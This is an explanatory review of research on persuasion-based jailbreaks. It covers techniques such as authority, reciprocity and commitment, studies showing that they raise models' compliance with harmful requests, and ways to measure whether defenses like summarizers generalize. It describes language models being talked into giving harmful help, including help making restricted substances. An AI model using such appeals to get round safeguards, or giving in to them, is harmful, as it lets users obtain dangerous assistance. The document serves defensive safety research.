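# Persuasion-based jailbreaks: do defenses against one technique cover the others?

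## How persuasion techniques became a test of AI safety

A persuasion-based jailbreak is an attempt to talk a language model into giving harmful help. The user cites an authority, appeals to sympathy, offers a favor or lays out reasons, but the request itself stays the same. Researchers have tested such attempts systematically since early 2024, using long lists of techniques taken from psychology, communication research and marketing. A defense may draw on only a few of these techniques. It is hard to find out whether it also protects against the others, partly because researchers use the same names for different techniques and count success differently.

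### Refusals and ways around them

A language model learns to write by predicting text from a vast stock of human writing, some of it dangerous. Developers then give the model safety training, in which people (or other models standing in for them) reward it for refusing harmful requests. This training mostly changes when the model answers and leaves much of its knowledge in place, so a differently worded question can still get the answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its safety training taught it to refuse. Worry about jailbreaks grew in 2026, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, after the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to pull its latest releases for fear that users could coax them into revealing security flaws in software.

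Some jailbreaks attach a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. A program produces the string by repeatedly altering its characters and keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. A role-play prompt is readable, and it tells the model to act as a certain character or sets the request inside an invented scene, such as a chapter of a novel. A persuasive paraphrase restates the plain request (the harmful request stated directly) in ordinary prose and adds a reason why the model should help.

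Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, called such paraphrases "persuasive adversarial prompts", or PAPs. They criticized safety research for treating models either as algorithms to break or as machines that follow instructions, and for paying little attention to ordinary users who simply argue. A filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch near-gibberish, but Zeng and colleagues left such filters out of their tests because persuasive paraphrases read as fluent English. Developers can also collect the role-play templates that circulate on websites, whereas persuasive paraphrases follow no template.

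Still, a small part of what this research counts as persuasion is also role-play. Three annotators checked 240 of the paraphrases and judged that 223 (92.9%) used the intended technique. But the writer also asked the model to take on a persona in 24, posed as a particular person in 21, and set up an imaginary scene in 19. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because lying about who you are means posing as someone else.

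### Forty techniques and seven principles

Zeng and colleagues drew up the longer of the two lists in common use, with 40 techniques. They call 31 ethical and 9 unethical, depending on whether the technique leaves the person being persuaded worse off. The text of their preprint groups the techniques into 13 broader strategies, but the table has 15 rows, so it is safer to cite individual techniques. Each entry has a name, a definition and an example of someone trying to persuade a smoker to quit. The table below applies some of the main techniques to that case.

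| Technique | What the persuader does | Getting someone to quit smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Reasons, without necessarily supplying much information | Smoking harms the heart and lungs and quitting undoes part of the damage, so quitting makes sense |
| Evidence-based persuasion | Brings data | Figures on how long former smokers live |
| Authority endorsement | Cites a trustworthy source | The national health agency advises every smoker to stop |
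| Expert endorsement | Cites a specialist | A lung doctor recommends stopping now |
| Social proof | Points to what other people do | Most smokers in the office have already quit |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request | Skip the morning cigarette first, then talk about the rest |
| Negative emotional appeal | Stirs up guilt, fear or anger | Think of your daughter visiting you in hospital |
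| Favor | Does something in the hope of a return | I covered your night shifts, so do this for me |
| Time pressure | Sets a deadline | The free course closes on Friday |
| Misrepresentation | Gives a false picture of self or situation | A person who never smoked claims to have quit |

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used this list in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* to audit what models do when developers train them to be persuasive. They split "exploiting weakness" into three narrower techniques, bringing the total to 42, and adapted a few of the definitions.

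The shorter list comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* popularized it outside psychology. *Unraveling SITT* (2025), which proposes a newer taxonomy for studying how language models detect influence, counts Cialdini's principles among the most recognized methods. Authority is the tendency to defer to credible experts and officials. Commitment is the wish to stay consistent with what one has said or done, so a smoker who has agreed to skip one cigarette finds it harder to refuse the next step. Liking is the tendency to cooperate with people one likes, and praise encourages it. Reciprocity is the felt duty to return a benefit. Scarcity makes an opportunity look more valuable because it is about to run out. Social proof is the tendency to follow what similar people do. Unity, the sense of belonging to the same group, was added later, and *Toward personalized persuasive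 social robots for behavior change in healthcare* lists only the other six. A brother who says "in this family we look after each other" before he brings up the cigarettes is appealing to unity.

### One label, several meanings

The two lists sometimes use the same word with different meanings. "Reciprocity" is the clearest example. In the definition Wei and colleagues give, it means adapting to the other person's arguments or way of speaking, sometimes by restating what they have just said. Answering a smoker's jokes with similar jokes would count. It would not be reciprocity in Cialdini's sense, because neither person owes the other a favor. The closest entry to Cialdini's reciprocity on the long list is "favor".

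"Authority" is less consistent, because its meaning changes even within one research group. On the long list, authority endorsement means citing a trustworthy source, such as a leading newspaper or an official body, and citing specialists is a separate entry. The group around Lennart Meincke at the Wharton School, which works with Cialdini's principles, has used the word for a famous expert who has supposedly assured the user that the model will help, and in a later experiment for a famous scientist who asks the question personally. A model could reasonably treat these cases differently, because it may be able to check a citation against what it knows but usually cannot check whether the user is a famous scientist.

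Other principles each cover several techniques. Commitment corresponds to three entries on the long list: foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face (opening with a request so large that the real one looks modest) and public commitment. Scarcity corresponds to two, shortage of supply and shortage of time, but the Wharton group's published examples of scarcity all involve time.

The names of persuasion techniques can mislead readers about how much a defense covers. A report that a model resists "reciprocity" may mean only that it withstands mimicry, which leaves open how it responds to a user who has just done it a favor. Expert endorsement and authority endorsement are nearly the same technique under different names, so a defense against one that also works against the other has generalized very little.

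### Many paraphrases and a strict judge

Zeng and colleagues ran two experiments and counted different things in each. The first was a broad scan. GPT-4 wrote three harmful requests for each of the 14 risk categories in the usage policies of OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, making 42 in all. A language model they had trained for the purpose rewrote each request 20 times with each of the 40 techniques, and they sent the resulting 33,600 paraphrases to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also served as the judge model, using a written rubric to grade each answer for harm from 1 to 5.

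An answer counted as a jailbreak only if the judge rated it 5. A 4 was counted the same as a flat refusal, so the measure missed partial help. The judge was reasonably reliable, with a kappa of 0.79 for agreement with human annotators in earlier work (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-3.5 blocked all of the plain requests, but for some combinations of technique and risk category, more than 60% of the paraphrases succeeded.

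In the second experiment, the researchers imitated a persistent user. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and tested them on five models: Meta's Llama 2 in its 7-billion-parameter chat version, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and two early Claude models. For each request, they tried one technique after another, each in a fresh conversation, until the judge reported a jailbreak. They allowed up to ten trials per request, each a pass through all 40 techniques. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, was between 92% and 94% on Llama 2 and the GPT models and close to zero on the Claude models.

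The 92% reflects up to 400 attempts per request, from ten trials of 40 techniques. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the rate would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are much harder than others, but a model that refuses nearly every time could still look highly vulnerable on this measure. The broad scan gives a better idea of how often a single paraphrase works, and the second experiment gives a better idea of what a persistent attacker can eventually get.

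Neither experiment isolates the effect of persuasion. Zeng and colleagues compared the paraphrases with the plain request, but a paraphrase is also longer and more polite, supplies a context, and often asks for something that sounds more general or more academic. A model might be responding to any of these differences. The design does have breadth. Each combination of technique and category was tested with three requests and 20 wordings, so a result does not depend on a single phrase. This breadth revealed a pattern that a narrower study would have missed, which is that the most effective techniques varied with what the user was asking for. Some appeals worked better for requests for unlicensed legal advice than for political campaigning, while others did the reverse. Zeng and colleagues concluded that blocking certain techniques would not be enough.

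The researchers also tested only single messages, each using one technique, and they acknowledge that this weakens some techniques. Foot-in-the-door, for example, requires the other side to have actually granted an earlier request, so a single message can mostly just describe the technique. All five models date from 2023, so the success rates are out of date, but the taxonomy and the paraphrasing method remain relevant.

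### The same prompt with and without the persuasion

The Wharton group, which includes Cialdini, approached the problem through experimental psychology. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The group used two requests that the model normally resists, one to insult the user and one for help making a restricted substance. For each of the seven principles, they wrote a version of the request that used the principle and a control version that did not. Compliance rose from 33% with the control versions to 72% with the versions that used a principle.

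The full study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026. The researchers dropped the insult request and kept the requests about substances, which they now chose by a set procedure. They sorted the entries on US federal lists of regulated drugs and chemicals by pharmacological category and tested every candidate on the models without persuasion. They then drew one substance from each of six categories, choosing only from those the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering.

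Each principle again got a pair of prompts. The control matched the persuasive prompt in length, tone and context but left out the principle. In a smoking example, both prompts in the authority pair might mention a famous lung doctor and a stranger, and differ only in which of them gives the advice. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions made 252 combinations, each tested in 500 conversations, for a total of 126,000. A judge model sorted the answers into no compliance, partial compliance (some of the substance but not the decisive details) and full compliance. Its grades correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones, and it rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle.

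The control lets this study show, as the earlier one could not, that adding a persuasive ingredient to an otherwise similar prompt makes a harmful answer more likely. But some controls match their persuasive versions better than others. The published control for commitment is the plain request, while the persuasive version first asks for something milder and gets an answer. Any difference in results could therefore come from the longer conversation, the related technical material or the example of the model being helpful, as well as from commitment itself. The reciprocity control has the opposite problem of being too similar to the persuasive version. In the pilot's published pair, the user does the model a favor in both versions and only the effort behind it differs, so a small effect there is weak evidence about favors themselves.

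Baseline compliance, measured with the control prompts, ranged from 19% to 57% in the 2026 study, depending on the principle. If the published commitment control is typical, models complied with the plain request 47% of the time, more often than with four of the seven persuasive prompts. Models still complied with those four more often than with their own controls. The headline result is therefore about how much persuasion adds to a given prompt, and it doesn't show that persuasion is the best way to get an answer.

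The study also tested only one pair of prompts per principle. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the 500 repetitions give a more reliable measure of how it responds to one prompt. They do not show how it would respond to another prompt built on the same principle. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking. For comparing principles, the effective sample size is closer to seven than to the total of 126,000 conversations.

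Persuasion raised compliance by 39 points in the pilot but only 16 in the full study. Models, requests and wording all changed between the two, so the smaller rise cannot be attributed to any one of them and is not clear evidence of progress in safety. Meincke and colleagues do think that reasoning models resist persuasion better, but they also note that the insult was an easier request. Neither figure is directly comparable with the results of the 2024 experiments. In their broad scan, Zeng and colleagues started with requests that GPT-3.5 refused when asked plainly, and tested whether persuasion could make it comply. The 2026 study deliberately used requests that models already granted some of the time, so a defense could do well on one kind of request and fail on the other.

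### Where the susceptibility may come from

Both groups suspect that models learn this susceptibility from their training data. In human writing, people defer to experts, return favors and go easy on members of their own group, and a model trained to continue such text may pick up the pattern. Meincke and colleagues add that the people who rate a model's answers during later training prefer polite and cooperative ones, and so may teach it to give in to social pressure. They call the resulting behavior "parahuman" and say they do not know the cause. Zeng and colleagues cite more than 1.5 million appearances of the word "persuasion" in C4, a large collection of web text used for training. This is weak evidence, because the count mostly reflects how often people write about persuasion rather than how often they practice it. Meincke and colleagues also infer from the effect on reasoning models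 that the susceptibility operates below the level of explicit reasoning. They may be right, but every model in their main study had reasoning switched on, so the study has no runs without reasoning for comparison.

How best to defend models against persuasion depends on why it works on them. If models have learned something like a general readiness to give in to social pressure, training against a few appeals might protect against the rest too. If they have instead learned many separate patterns, such as deferring to experts, returning favors and rushing to meet deadlines, each may need its own defense. A defense could then work very well on the techniques its builders anticipated and fail on others. Neither study was designed to distinguish these possibilities, which would require an experiment that withholds some techniques from the defense's builders until the test.

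## How to measure whether a defense carries over

A defense generalizes when it works on cases that its builders did not use to make it. Researchers use the term for success on new requests, new persuasion techniques, other kinds of jailbreak or other models. Only a test on new persuasion techniques can show whether a defense against some techniques also protects against the rest.

### Four things called generalization

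The mildest test changes only the request and keeps the persuasion technique the same. For example, developers might train a model to resist appeals to authority in requests about fraud, then test it on appeals to authority in requests about privacy violations. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model that takes images as well as text. The researchers took 50 refusals and 50 successful jailbreaks from one category of harm, measured how the model's internal activity differed between them, and used the difference to build a defense. They then tested the defense on four other categories. Similarly, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, split their data by question, so the same persuasion techniques appear in both training and testing.

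A defense can also carry over to a different kind of jailbreak. When Zeng and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to resist persuasion, the success rate of a near-gibberish attack fell from 86% to zero. However, a defense that stops this attack could still fail against flattery.

The reverse can happen too. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a simulated scammer tried to talk AI agents into sending money or revealing private data. On the Chinese version of the test, a safety prompt cut the scammer's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, a 97% reduction. When the scammer also used prompt injection, inserting direct commands to the agent, the same safety prompt cut the success rate only from 68.8% to 45.0%, a 35% reduction.

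Finally, a defense built with one model may work on another. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a defense that protects AI search from web pages that try to manipulate its answers. One model builds a library of experience that another model can use. Across five models, attacks succeeded between 4% and 9% of the time, whichever model had built the library.

"Transfer" can also refer to attacks, in which case more transfer is worse. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma models succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on that generation, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on others. These figures describe how specialized the attacks were and don't involve a defense.

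### Holding techniques out

To test whether a defense transfers across techniques, researchers have to build it using some techniques, hold out others, and test it on both. They can put the results in a table where each row is a defense, labeled with the techniques used to build it, and each column is a technique in the test.

With 40 techniques, testing a defense against each one on all the techniques would require 40 defenses and 1,600 tests. Leaving out one family of techniques at a time needs fewer defenses. Researchers might train on everything except emotional appeals, test on emotional appeals, and then repeat this with another family. Training on a single technique, such as appeals to authority, shows how far resistance to that technique alone extends to others. Leaving out one family is closer to the situation of a developer who has prepared for every appeal they could think of and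 worries about having missed one.

Each cell needs a measure of how much the defense helped. The reduction, R, is the share of successful attacks that the defense removed:

R = 1 − (success rate with the defense ÷ success rate without it)

The transfer ratio compares this reduction on a held-out technique with the reduction on a trained one:

Transfer ratio = R on the held-out technique ÷ R on the trained technique

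"Trained" techniques include those the developers used to write or tune an instruction. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the developers built the defense using only appeals to authority.

| Technique | Role | Success without defense | Success with defense | R | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Trained | 60% | 6% | 0.90 | – |
| Emotion | Held out | 30% | 15% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
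| Logic | Held out | 60% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A ratio of 1 means the defense reduces attack success by the same proportion for both techniques. A ratio of 0 means it has no effect on the held-out technique, and a negative ratio means it makes that technique more successful. In this example, a little over half of the protection carries over to emotion and less than a quarter to logic. In percentage points, the two results would look nearly the same, because success falls by 15 points for emotion and 12 for logic.

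The transfer ratio needs to appear alongside R and the success rates because a weak defense that removes 10% of successes on every technique has a perfect ratio of 1. When R on the trained technique is close to zero, the ratio can also vary widely and means very little.

The result also depends on which techniques the researchers hold out. Holding out one of two near-duplicates, such as authority and expert endorsement, almost guarantees a high ratio. Holding out a whole family is a stricter test, but techniques from different families may still affect a model in similar ways. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025), models that gave way to an expert's rebuke also tended to give way to emotional pressure (a correlation of 0.74), while models that gave way to mimicry tended to resist authority (−0.51). *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that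 flattery and pressure to agree with a group act through different pathways inside a model. Both papers are about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, so the same groupings may not apply to harmful requests. But they suggest choosing held-out techniques by measured similarity as well as by name.

Developers must test the held-out technique on new requests, because the model may have learned to refuse the specific requests it saw in training. They must also ignore the held-out results when they choose between versions of a defense. If one language model writes every paraphrase, the prompts will share similar phrasing across all the techniques, and a defense may respond to that phrasing instead of the persuasion. Using a different writer for the held-out prompts would help to rule this out.

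### Experiments with held-out appeals

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, ran a test of this kind on factual multiple-choice questions. They started with questions a model could answer correctly, then added appeals for a particular wrong answer. Each question had nine appeals, three based on credibility, three on emotion and three on logic. The researchers traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which pieces of the text it draws on. The appeals shifted these heads from the correct option to the targeted wrong one.

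The researchers then trained a small correction to the heads. For each of four open models, they trained it on two families of appeals and tested it on the third, using new questions. They also didn't use the third family to choose between versions. Accuracy under the withheld appeals rose by 8.5 to 45.2 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and withheld family.

Transfer here is the gain in accuracy on the withheld family minus the gain on the trained families. The 95% confidence interval for this difference excluded zero in only one of the 12 cases, Llama-3 8B trained without emotional appeals, where accuracy rose by 16.7 points on those appeals and 27.4 on the other families. Even this result may be due to chance, since 12 independent comparisons would produce at least one like it nearly half the time if there were no real differences. The test sets were also small, apparently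 a few dozen questions per model, so the comparisons could easily have missed real gaps of several points.

If every wrong answer counts as a success for the persuader, the published averages give transfer ratios between about 0.67 and 1.33. The choice of measure also affects the comparison. When Llama-3 was trained without logical appeals, it improved more on them (24.6 points) than on the families it was trained on (18.3), but the transfer ratio was about 0.92 because logical appeals had succeeded more often before training.

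This is good evidence that a defense can carry over between broad families of appeals, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks. The affected heads respond to keywords in the appeal, such as the name of the wrong answer. All three families push the model toward a named option, so part of what carried over may be resistance to an appeal that names the wrong answer. A harmful request has no list of options and usually no false claim the model could check against what it knows. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism operates when a model writes freely.

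In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) came closer to training on one technique. They trained models to resist users who claim authority, at three levels of forcefulness, then tested them on forms of pressure absent from the training data, including suggested wrong answers, expressions of doubt and flattery. Sycophancy in response to suggested answers fell by up to 17 points, though typically by less. Another test placed the authority claim in a story, such as a user mentioning what a doctor said. This changes the wording but not the technique, so it belongs in the trained column of the table. Like the multiple-choice experiment, this one measured whether models changed their answers, not whether they complied with harmful requests.

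Published tests of jailbreak defenses can be harder to place in such a table. Zeng and colleagues trained one defense on paraphrases from their scan of all 40 techniques, so there were none left to hold out. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) includes unseen jailbreaks but reports a single score for seen and unseen ones together.

### When any success counts

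The score that Zeng and colleagues used for their defenses makes transfer especially hard to see. As in their second experiment, they counted a jailbreak as successful if any of up to 400 attempts (ten trials of each of 40 techniques) succeeded. If attempts are independent, a defense that cuts the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1% lowers the overall score only from 98% to 33%. This defense would prevent 90% of successful attempts, but R calculated from the overall scores would be 0.66.

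Now suppose a defense completely blocks 39 techniques and leaves one that works 10% of the time. If the attacker gets ten tries with each technique, the overall success rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A defense that lets every technique through about 0.26% of the time would have the same overall rate. A developer would want to fix these defenses in quite different ways, because the first transfers to all but one technique and the second fails occasionally against all 40.

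Researchers also can't recover the missing detail by counting which technique succeeded on each request. The attempts stopped at the first success, so later techniques were tried only on requests where the earlier ones had failed. To measure transfer, researchers need to run every technique on every request and report the success rate per attempt.

### Small samples and low starting rates

Zeng and colleagues tested their defenses on 50 requests, so a 2% success rate means one request succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.05% to 11%. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) uses 300 requests, and a 2% rate on that many would have an interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The dataset turns those requests into 1,800 persuasive prompts in English, but these are not 1,800 independent tests, because versions of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together. Sun and colleagues allowed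 for this by resampling whole questions, with all their appeals, when they calculated their intervals.

Ratios are even less certain, because the numerator and denominator both contain error. If the invented example used 100 requests per technique, and the runs with and without the defense were treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for R would be about 0.13 to 0.71 for emotion and −0.04 to 0.38 for logic. The intervals overlap, so even the difference between 0.50 and 0.20 could be partly noise. Testing the same requests in both runs would usually give a more precise estimate, provided the analysis accounts for the pairing.

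Low starting rates make this worse. If a technique succeeds on two of 100 requests without a defense and on one with it, R is 0.50 because of a single request. If it never succeeds without the defense, R is undefined. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues left the Claude models out of their defense tests because those models already resisted the paraphrases. A low starting rate may also have little to do with safety, as when a weak model fails to give harmful help because it misunderstood the request.

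Testing a defense only on prompts that have already worked biases the result in the defense's favor. Model answers vary from run to run, so some of those prompts would fail the next time even without a defense. If researchers assume a starting success rate of 100%, they credit the defense with those failures. They can correct for this by running the selected prompts again without the defense and using the new success rate as the baseline.

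### Judge errors and missing controls

The definition of success can change the measured success rate by a factor of ten. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacks transferred to Gemma 3 from other generations got something other than a refusal 44% to 46% of the time, but the judge found harmful content in only 4.5% to 6.7% of cases. An earlier version of the work reported the higher figures as the success rate of transferred attacks.

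Even a small error by the judge can make complete transfer look partial. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless answers as harmful, and a defense stops every attack. If authority's true success rate was 60% before the defense, the measured rate falls from 61.2% to 3%, and R is 0.95. If emotion's was 10%, the measured rate falls from 12.7% to 3%, and R is 0.76. The transfer ratio is then 0.80 instead of 1, only because emotion's success rate started lower.

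Judge models may also be open to persuasion. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) examines seven techniques, including authority, flattery and reciprocity, that can influence a judge when they appear in the text it grades. In a jailbreak test, an answer that repeats the user's appeal could get a different grade from one that gives the same help without it. People should check the judge's grades separately for each technique, because the average agreement between people and the judge can hide a problem with one of them.

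A matched control without persuasion helps show what a defense has changed. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that stating a wrong answer without argument swayed models more than persuasion did. On average, models gave in to the bare statement 57.9% of the time, to an appeal to authority 45.1% of the time, and to social pressure 39.8% of the time. If researchers compare only persuasive prompts before and after adding a defense, they cannot tell whether the model resists persuasion better or has become more cautious about everything. Running the matched controls with and without the defense would separate the two effects.

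### Attackers who adapt and users who mean no harm

A fixed set of prompts tests a defense against attacks that can't respond to it. Zeng and colleagues tested existing defenses on paraphrases from their earlier experiment, so the model that wrote the paraphrases could not adjust. The scammer in the experiment by He and colleagues does adjust, for example by switching from urgency to emotional pressure after a rejection. This is more realistic, but when a conversation mixes several techniques, it is hard to tell which one caused the result. Fixed prompts are better for filling in the table, and an adaptive attacker is better for checking whether the protection holds when the attacker changes technique.

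None of these measures penalizes a model for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an R of 1 on every technique and a perfect transfer ratio. The test therefore has to measure over-refusal too, and the harmless requests should use the same appeals as the harmful ones. For example, a model should help a smoker who cites a lung doctor and asks how to quit. If it refuses, it may have learned to refuse anyone who mentions an expert. These tests also need reasonably large samples, because ten refusals in 100 harmless requests give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18% for the refusal rate.

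Comparisons are fairer when researchers limit this side effect in advance. Sun and colleagues considered only versions of their correction that kept validation accuracy on unpersuaded questions at 90% or more. Researchers could similarly compare jailbreak defenses at the same over-refusal rate, so that none gets a better transfer ratio just by refusing more often.

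## Defenses that rewrite the request

A developer can keep a persuasive paraphrase from reaching the model by having a second program rewrite each message and pass on only the new version. The model stays unchanged, so the method also suits developers who build on someone else's model and can't retrain it.

Zeng and colleagues tested several such defenses on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in early 2024, using the same 50 requests and ten-trial limit as their second experiment. The models are old, so the results are most useful for comparing the defenses with one another.

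### Rewording and scrambling

Most of these methods come from work on near-gibberish attacks, which depend on an exact string of characters. In rephrasing, another language model rewrites the message in new words. Retokenizing splits words in unusual places to change the tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads, so "smoking" might become "sm ok ing".

Random alteration defenses make several copies of the message, randomly change each one and compare the model's answers. If a jailbreak depends on its exact wording, the model will refuse most of the altered copies, and the system can then block the original. One version deletes about 30% of the tokens in each of 20 copies. Others make ten copies and insert, swap or overwrite up to 20% of the characters in each.

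The table gives the attack success rates that Zeng and colleagues measured, again counting a request as a success if any attempt worked. The last column gives any scores they reported for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10.

| Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rephrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
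| Retokenizing | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Random deletion | 82% | 84% | 80% | – |
| Random insertion | 92% | 88% | 86% | – |
| Random swapping | 92% | 76% | 80% | – |
| Random overwriting | 92% | 86% | 84% | – |
| Prompted summarizer | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Fine-tuned summarizer | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Random alteration did little, probably because typos don't change the argument. It also had little effect on newer models. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), it lowered the success of an attack based on ethical reasoning by at most 12 percentage points across four models.

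Rephrasing did better but has the same basic problem. If a user writes that a lung doctor told them to quit smoking and asks for a plan, a good rephrasing will mention a pulmonologist instead, and the appeal to an expert will be as strong as before. Rephrasing also fails against some role-play. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CCFC*, tested it against an attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction. The attack succeeded every time on Vicuna, an older open model, with or without rephrasing.

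Retokenizing was more effective than rephrasing on Llama 2 but less effective on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the GPT models understood the altered text better. If so, some of the protection on Llama 2 came from confusion, and that protection will weaken as models get better at reading altered text. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence of this confusion. Retokenizing harmless requests lowered the quality of Llama 2's answers from 4.06 to 3.27 out of 5. GPT-4 lost only 0.22 points out of 10 on MT-Bench.

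### Keeping only the request

A summarizer reduces the whole message to its core request, usually in one sentence. The model receives only this summary and either answers or refuses. Zeng and colleagues tested two summarizers, GPT-4 prompted to state the core question and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on persuasive paraphrases paired with the plain requests behind them.

This method should transfer across techniques because a summarizer doesn't have to recognize an appeal to remove it. For example, three users might ask for a plan for quitting smoking, one by citing a lung doctor, one by mentioning a worried daughter and one by offering a favor in return. A summarizer should turn all three messages into "Write a plan for quitting smoking". If the request is harmful, the model gets the plain version that its safety training taught it to refuse. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a defense that checks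 prompts before the model's answer goes out, adds that a jailbreak has to get past the defense and still carry enough of the harmful intent to produce a harmful answer. Attackers therefore have to include the request even when they invent new appeals.

The prompted summarizer's results only partly support this. Its developers gave it no examples of persuasion, so all 40 techniques were new to it, and it still beat rephrasing on all three models. But if it had always returned the plain request, attack success should have fallen almost to zero. Llama 2 refused every plain AdvBench request in the tests by Hu and colleagues, whereas 22% of requests got through the prompted summarizer at least once. Each request had up to 400 attempts, so an occasional bad summary was enough to let it through.

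In one published example, the user makes an emotional appeal and then asks only for a high-level description of something dangerous. Rephrasing kept both the appeal and the mild wording, and GPT-4 answered. The fine-tuned summarizer turned the message into a blunt request for instructions, and GPT-4 refused. The attack had added an appeal and softened the request, and the summarizer had learned to undo both changes because the correct answer in each of its training examples was the original harmful request. A summarizer without this training might accurately report the softened version. That could explain much of the gap between 46% and 2% on GPT-4, though Zeng and colleagues did not test it.

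The same tendency could cause problems for honest users, because the summarizer may turn a request for only a high-level description into a more harmful one.

### How new the techniques were

The fine-tuned summarizer has by far the best results in the table, but they don't cleanly test transfer. According to the paper's appendix, its training data included 50 persuasive paraphrases drawn at random from a pool of 230. The pool came from the scan of all 40 techniques, and Zeng and colleagues balanced it across techniques and risk categories.

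The random draw may still have left out some techniques. If the pool was spread evenly, each technique had five or six paraphrases in it, and a draw of 50 would miss about ten techniques on average. But if the attempts covered all 40 techniques, as the ten-trial limit implies, then under the strict scoring a 2% overall rate means that the techniques left out of the draw also failed on at least 49 of the 50 requests.

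This is still weak evidence about new techniques. The paper does not list which techniques were missing from the training data, and any of them may have had a near-duplicate there. The training and test prompts were also closely related, because Zeng and colleagues used the same pool of 230 examples to train the model that wrote the test paraphrases. The summarizer could therefore have learned that model's style. They describe the defender as knowing what kind of paraphrases to expect. The requests were different, though, since the training examples came from the 42 requests in the scan and the test used AdvBench.

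The prompted summarizer therefore better indicates how well summarizing works against an unfamiliar appeal, while the fine-tuned one shows how much a developer can gain by preparing for a known attacker.

### The same summarizers on other jailbreaks

Zeng and colleagues also tested both summarizers on two attacks that don't use the persuasion list. In PAIR, a language model keeps revising a prompt until it works, while GCG uses near-gibberish text. The fine-tuned summarizer cut PAIR's success rate from 30% to zero on Llama 2, from 42% to 6% on GPT-3.5 and from 54% to 6% on GPT-4. It cut GCG's success rate from 16% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 86% to 8% on GPT-3.5. GCG never worked on GPT-4, even without the defense.

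The fine-tuned summarizer was trained only on persuasion, and its success against GCG must come mostly from summarizing itself, since a one-sentence summary would leave out a string of gibberish. The prompted summarizer, which had no such training, did just as well against GCG, leaving attack success rates of 0% on Llama 2 and 8% on GPT-3.5. Training made more difference against PAIR on GPT-4, where the prompted summarizer left a success rate of 20%.

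The Claude models resisted persuasion but were vulnerable to some role-play prompts. Zeng and colleagues combined 77 handwritten templates, and several machine-made variants of each, with 50 harmful requests. Of the 26,950 resulting prompts, 69 worked on the older Claude model and 1,269 on the newer one, but none worked on either model with the fine-tuned summarizer in place.

### What summarizing costs

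The fine-tuned summarizer lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.97 to 6.65, and the prompted one lowered it slightly more. The paper's table lists these scores for GPT-4, but its text uses them for the trade-off on GPT-3.5, so the effect on one of the two models is unknown. The Claude models' scores fell by similar amounts, from 8.31 to 6.04 and from 8.10 to 6.03.

A loss of two points is large but unsurprising. A smoker might paste in a diary of when they smoke and ask for a quitting plan built around it. If the model receives only the core request, a plan for quitting, it will write a generic one. Fine-tuning the summarizer did not solve the problem, perhaps because of how Zeng and colleagues built the harmless half of the training data. They added 50 ordinary instructions to stop the summarizer from finding harm everywhere, and used the prompted summarizer to write the summaries. The fine-tuned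 version probably learned to leave out the same details.

The tasks in MT-Bench are ordinary ones, so the scores also reveal little about over-refusal of harmless requests that come with an appeal.

### Intent extraction since 2025

Later defenses are designed to keep the benefit of a summary without losing the details. Chen and colleagues use the summary only for a safety check. The model first lists the core intents in a message. The system then sends it each intent as a separate question, preceded by a short phrase chosen because it elicits refusals. If the model refuses any of them, the system refuses the whole message. Otherwise, the model answers the original message.

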